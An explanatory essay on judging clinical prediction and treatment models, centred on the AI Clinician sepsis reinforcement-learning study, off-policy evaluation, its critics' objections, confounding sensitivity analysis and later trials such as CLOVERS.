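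### Randomising access to the model

Randomly sending patients home or to hospital would remove the confounding, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some severely ill patients would go home. They proposed randomising clinicians instead, so that only some had access to the model when deciding where to treat a patient. All of them would still use their own judgement. The model would have proved useful if clinicians with access to it sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as those of the other clinicians.

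Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend essentially the same design, a cluster randomised trial that randomly selects which caregivers can use the model. This design requires no assumption about why doctors choose a treatment. It is also more reliable than comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model, since other policies may have changed too. Where such a trial is impossible, they suggest smaller clinical studies.

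A trial can still miss harm to a small group. In the invented hospital, the rule for sending patients home raises overall mortality from 11.6% to 13.8%. A trial would need about 3,600 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and more if patients of the same doctor have similar outcomes. If only 1% of patients had asthma, the trial would need about 340,000 in each arm. But a trial that analyzed patients with asthma separately would need only about 50 of them in each arm, because the rule raises their risk of death from 8% to 30%.

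Someone therefore has to name the groups at risk before the trial begins. A readable model helps because doctors can ask which of its terms reflect the care patients received. They can't find every such group this way, because patients who differ in something the model doesn't use may also be harmed.

A trial's result also depends on how clinicians used the model. If they ignored it for patients with asthma, the trial would show no harm, but a hospital that later applied the model's rule automatically would get a different result. Changing the threshold or retraining the model raises the same problem. Applying the result elsewhere assumes that clinicians there will respond to the predictions as those in the trial did. A hospital can partly check this assumption by recording how often its doctors follow the advice, and for which patients. Replacing doctors' decisions with a sequence of recommended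 treatments requires records that contain much more information. They must show how patients would fare under a policy that no doctor has followed.

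## The AI Clinician and treatment rules learned from hospital records

Sepsis often causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can harm a patient's organs, and the right balance between the two treatments is still debated, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a program called the AI Clinician to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They concluded that the value of its treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of doctors' treatments. This is explicitly a claim about what would happen if doctors acted differently, whereas the pneumonia models predicted deaths under existing care. In an Imperial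 College London press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton wrote that the system could predict the best treatment strategy.

### How the program learned

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions with sepsis, training on 80% of them and using the rest to choose between models. They tested the final model on 79,073 admissions from 128 intensive-care units in eRI, a separate US database owned by Philips.

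The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted steps with similar measurements into 750 groups, called states. For each drug, the researchers used five dose levels: none, and four ranges that each contained a quarter of the doses doctors had given. Combining the levels gave 25 possible treatments, called actions, at each step.

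The next task was to count how often patients in state $s$ who received treatment $a$ moved to each other state $s'$. These counts gave estimated probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$. The program received a reward $R$ of +100 if a patient survived and −100 if the patient died, and it looked for the treatment with the highest long-term value in each state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

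The factor $\gamma = 0.99$ gives slightly less weight to later rewards. To solve the equation, the program started with random treatments, calculated their values, switched each state to its best treatment, and repeated the last two steps until nothing changed. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to every state. Learning a policy from rewards is called reinforcement learning.

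The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In eRI, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and under the policy they would have received them 30% of the time. As evidence for the policy, Komorowski and colleagues reported that its estimated value in eRI was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to its recommendations.

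### Estimating the value of a policy nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would have done from records of decisions made under an old one. The usual method is a form of importance weighting in which treatments take the place of inputs. If patient $n$ had outcome $R_n$, the estimated value is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

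Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a policy chooses treatment $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If the new policy always chooses the same treatment in a given state, a record's weight becomes zero at the first step where the doctor chose a different treatment.

Suppose doctors agree with the new policy half the time at each of ten steps. Only 1 record in 1,024 follows the policy throughout, so about 10 of 10,000 patients' records count towards the estimate, each with a weight of 1,024. If two of those ten patients died, the estimated mortality is 20%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Over the 18 steps in a full 72-hour record, only 1 record in 262,144 would follow the policy, and eRI has fewer than a third that many patients.

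In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured this loss using a similar sepsis policy and the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 received treatment that matched the policy throughout. Those patients averaged 3.7 four-hour steps in intensive care, compared with 13 for all patients. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment would still have matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

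Komorowski and colleagues partly avoided zero weights by evaluating a softened policy that chose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and another treatment 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, the policy is about 2,400 times less likely to choose any one of them than the recommended treatment. A record in which clinicians departed from the recommendation even once therefore usually gets very little weight.

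They also divided by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, a method called weighted importance sampling. This keeps the estimate within the possible range, whereas Gottesman and colleagues found that unweighted estimates could be many orders of magnitude outside it. But the weighted estimate is biased in small samples, and if one record has nearly all the weight, the estimate is roughly that patient's outcome.

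Gottesman and colleagues give a rough way to convert the AI Clinician's estimated values into mortality rates. If mortality is $m$, the average record has $T$ steps and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the value is about $100\,\gamma^T(1-2m)$. With 14 steps, the average in the Boston data, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% of eRI patients who died in hospital. The policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Even without discounting later rewards, it corresponds to only 8%.

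Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed, and they did not claim to have found a way to prevent most sepsis deaths. Such a large apparent benefit from adjusting two familiar treatments is a reason to distrust the estimate.

### Why giving no drugs looked better than what doctors did

In most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues had built, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out this warning sign in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

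An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 900 are mildly ill, and 5% of these die with or without drugs. The other 100 are severely ill, and 50% of these die with drugs and 90% without. Doctors give drugs to all the severely ill patients and some of the others. Overall mortality is 9.5%, and it would be 13.5% if nobody received drugs. But only mildly ill patients went without drugs, so weighted importance sampling estimates the no-drug mortality at 5%.

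Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the method evaluates a no-drug policy on only the healthiest patients, but argued that this could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because its policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This rules out the simplest version of the criticism, that the program had learned to withhold drugs. It doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the policy were representative, and the 25 patients in the earlier study clearly were not.

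Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the AI Clinician. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence about the original because, as Komorowski and colleagues replied, it comes from a single patient, and the reproduction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors.

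A better reason for concern is that Gottesman and colleagues found the same tendency more generally. Learned policies often recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured options that doctors had rarely tried. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoided off-policy evaluation for sepsis, partly because a policy that withheld treatment from critically ill patients could score very highly.

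### Four assumptions behind the claim

| Assumption | Can the records test it? |
|---|---|
| Nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of treatment and survival. | No. Doctors have to judge whether the records contain what guides their decisions. |
| Doctors sometimes made the choices the new policy would make, over whole sequences of steps. | Yes, by counting the records that follow the policy and examining their weights. |
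| A patient's state captures everything in their history that matters. | Partly. One can check whether earlier measurements help predict what happens to patients in the same state. |
| The hospital that will use the policy resembles the hospitals that supplied the data. | Partly, if that hospital has records. They can't show what will change next year. |

The first assumption is the no-confounding condition from the pneumonia case, but here it has to hold at every step. In the interview with Weights & Biases, Lipton gives sepsis treatment as his example of off-policy learning that depends on this assumption, although he adds that such problems may be the most important ones to work on.

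Knowing how doctors work can reveal some confounding. Doctors may stop vasopressors when they consider further treatment futile, and the patient usually dies soon afterwards. Komorowski and colleagues excluded these cases because the doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. Since the records did not state why vasopressors were stopped, the researchers excluded anyone who had received them, was no longer receiving them at the end of the data, and died within 24 hours. This may also have removed some patients whose doctors stopped the drug too early, which would make stopping it look safer than it is.

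On overlap, Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had allowed only fairly common decisions. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. This safeguard is useful for a single decision but weak for a sequence. If 5% of patients receive the recommended treatment at each step, only 1 in 8,000 receives it three times in a row.

The third assumption looks doubtful too. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states, learned a policy, then repeated this with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies' treatments matched the first policy's only 26% of the time, and only 14% with 200 states. If each patient has a single best treatment, most, if not all, of these policies must differ from the best one.

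Four-hour steps also lose information. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient who has a collapse in blood pressure, receives a vasopressor, and recovers within the same step. The average pressure can look normal, so the program may learn that patients with normal pressure need vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse but called it a compromise with the available data. They also defended judging treatments by survival instead of blood pressure, since trials had found that short-term measurements can improve while survival worsens.

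Testing the policy in eRI was a limited check on the fourth assumption. The researchers excluded 331 of eRI's 459 intensive-care units because of inadequate data. Jeter and colleagues also noticed that receiving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the policy recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in Boston but with no visible difference in eRI. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this to the smaller Boston test set and to real uncertainty about the effects of restricting fluids.

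Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, turn most of these concerns into three questions for readers: whether the program had every variable that influenced the doctors, how many patients the evaluation effectively used, and whether the policy will behave as intended in future. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both these guidelines and the AI Clinician paper, so the two sides agreed on more than the tone of the exchange with Jeter and colleagues suggests.

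### Patients who happened to receive the recommended dose

Patients did best when their doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations, a finding that seems to need no complicated weighting. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three policies' curves of mortality against the difference between given and recommended dose were indistinguishable.

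This happens because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most doses a policy can recommend are small compared with the largest doses doctors give. So whatever the policy, the patients whose doses were far from the recommendation are mostly those who received very large doses.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that they had averaged the difference in dose over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than the policy recommended and later a litre less counted as having followed it. They published new curves based on the total absolute difference, but this does not remove the confounding by severity.

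### How much confounding would reverse the result?

Researchers can't use records to show that confounding is absent, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. They replace the assumption of no confounding with a limit on its strength, then raise that limit until the claimed benefit disappears.

Suppose two groups of patients have identical records, but 12% of those who received a recommended dose died, compared with 18% of those who did not receive it. The table shows how an unrecorded severe illness could produce this difference even if the dose had no effect.

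| Patients | Severely ill | Others | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 who received the recommended dose | 27 of 100 died | 45 of 500 died | 72 (12%) |
| 600 who did not | 81 of 300 died | 27 of 300 died | 108 (18%) |

Severe illness triples the risk of death here and is three times as common in the second group. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding published a formula for the weakest confounding that could be enough. If the ratio of the two death rates is $r$ and the confounder is equally strongly associated with treatment and with death, each association must be at least

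$$r + \sqrt{r(r-1)}.$$

For $r = 1.5$, this is about 2.4. An intensive-care doctor can't say whether confounding is exactly zero but may well have a view on whether the records omit a confounder that strong. To help judge this, analysts can remove a recorded variable, such as lactate, and see how far the estimate moves. If confounding much weaker than lactate's could overturn the result, the result is fragile.

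Sequences of decisions make the problem worse. Suppose unrecorded information could make the estimated probability of each treatment wrong by a factor of up to 1.2 in either direction. Over ten steps, these errors could multiply to make a patient's weight wrong by a factor of up to 6.2. If the weighted mortality among patients who followed the policy is 10%, the simplest worst-case calculation gives a range from 0.3% to 81%. Better methods can narrow this range by ruling out combinations of errors that could not occur together, but they need more information or more assumptions.

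*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) instead allows each probability of moving between states to be wrong by up to a factor of $\Lambda$ and estimates the policy's value in the worst case. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the value from one estimator fell from 0.53 with no error allowed to 0.52 for $\Lambda = 2$ and 0.34 for $\Lambda = 4$. A second estimator gave a higher value for $\Lambda = 2$ than for no error, which is impossible for a true worst case, so the estimates are noisy.

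Another option is to use recorded measurements as indirect evidence of what is missing. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests this in a sepsis simulator that hides part of each patient's state. The method assumes that the recorded measurements carry enough information about the hidden part. This differs from assuming no confounding, but it isn't obviously safer. Researchers can check the method's answer against the correct one in a simulator, but not with hospital records.

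### Later studies

Komorowski and colleagues said in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, might have learned some wrong decisions, and needed testing on new patients as they are treated. Some later papers have been less careful. *TECM* (2025) used existing records to compare five learning algorithms for dosing the blood thinner heparin in surgical patients with sepsis, and reports that all the resulting strategies "reduce mortality". Without a trial, that reduction is an estimate that depends on the same assumptions.

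The review *Transforming sepsis management* describes OVISS, a 2025 study of when to start the drug vasopressin, as a prospective validation of this approach, which appears to be a mistake. OVISS derived a rule from existing records and tested it on other existing records, so its finding that patients did better when their treatment matched the rule could still reflect confounding.

Researchers have also studied how doctors respond to the AI Clinician's advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians used an interactive version on real past cases. They often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 doctors prescribed doses for cases drawn from 24 patients. AI suggestions changed the doses they chose, but adding a simple explanation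 did not increase the effect. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) continued this work with a randomised study of written cases and simulated outcomes.

These experiments matter because off-policy evaluation assumes that doctors follow the policy completely. If doctors accept its vasopressor dose but not its fluid dose, patients receive treatment under a third policy that neither the original doctors nor the program chose. None of the three experiments measured whether real patients lived longer.

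A randomised US trial called CLOVERS, reported in 2023, tested something close to the AI Clinician's average advice in 1,563 patients with low blood pressure caused by sepsis. Doctors gave one group less fluid and earlier vasopressors, and the other group more fluid. About 14% of the first group and 15% of the second died within 90 days, a difference that chance could easily explain. This result doesn't support the idea that changing the balance of these two treatments could prevent most sepsis deaths. It doesn't refute the AI Clinician either, because the AI Clinician adjusts doses to each patient, and a strategy that helps some patients and harms others may have no effect on average.
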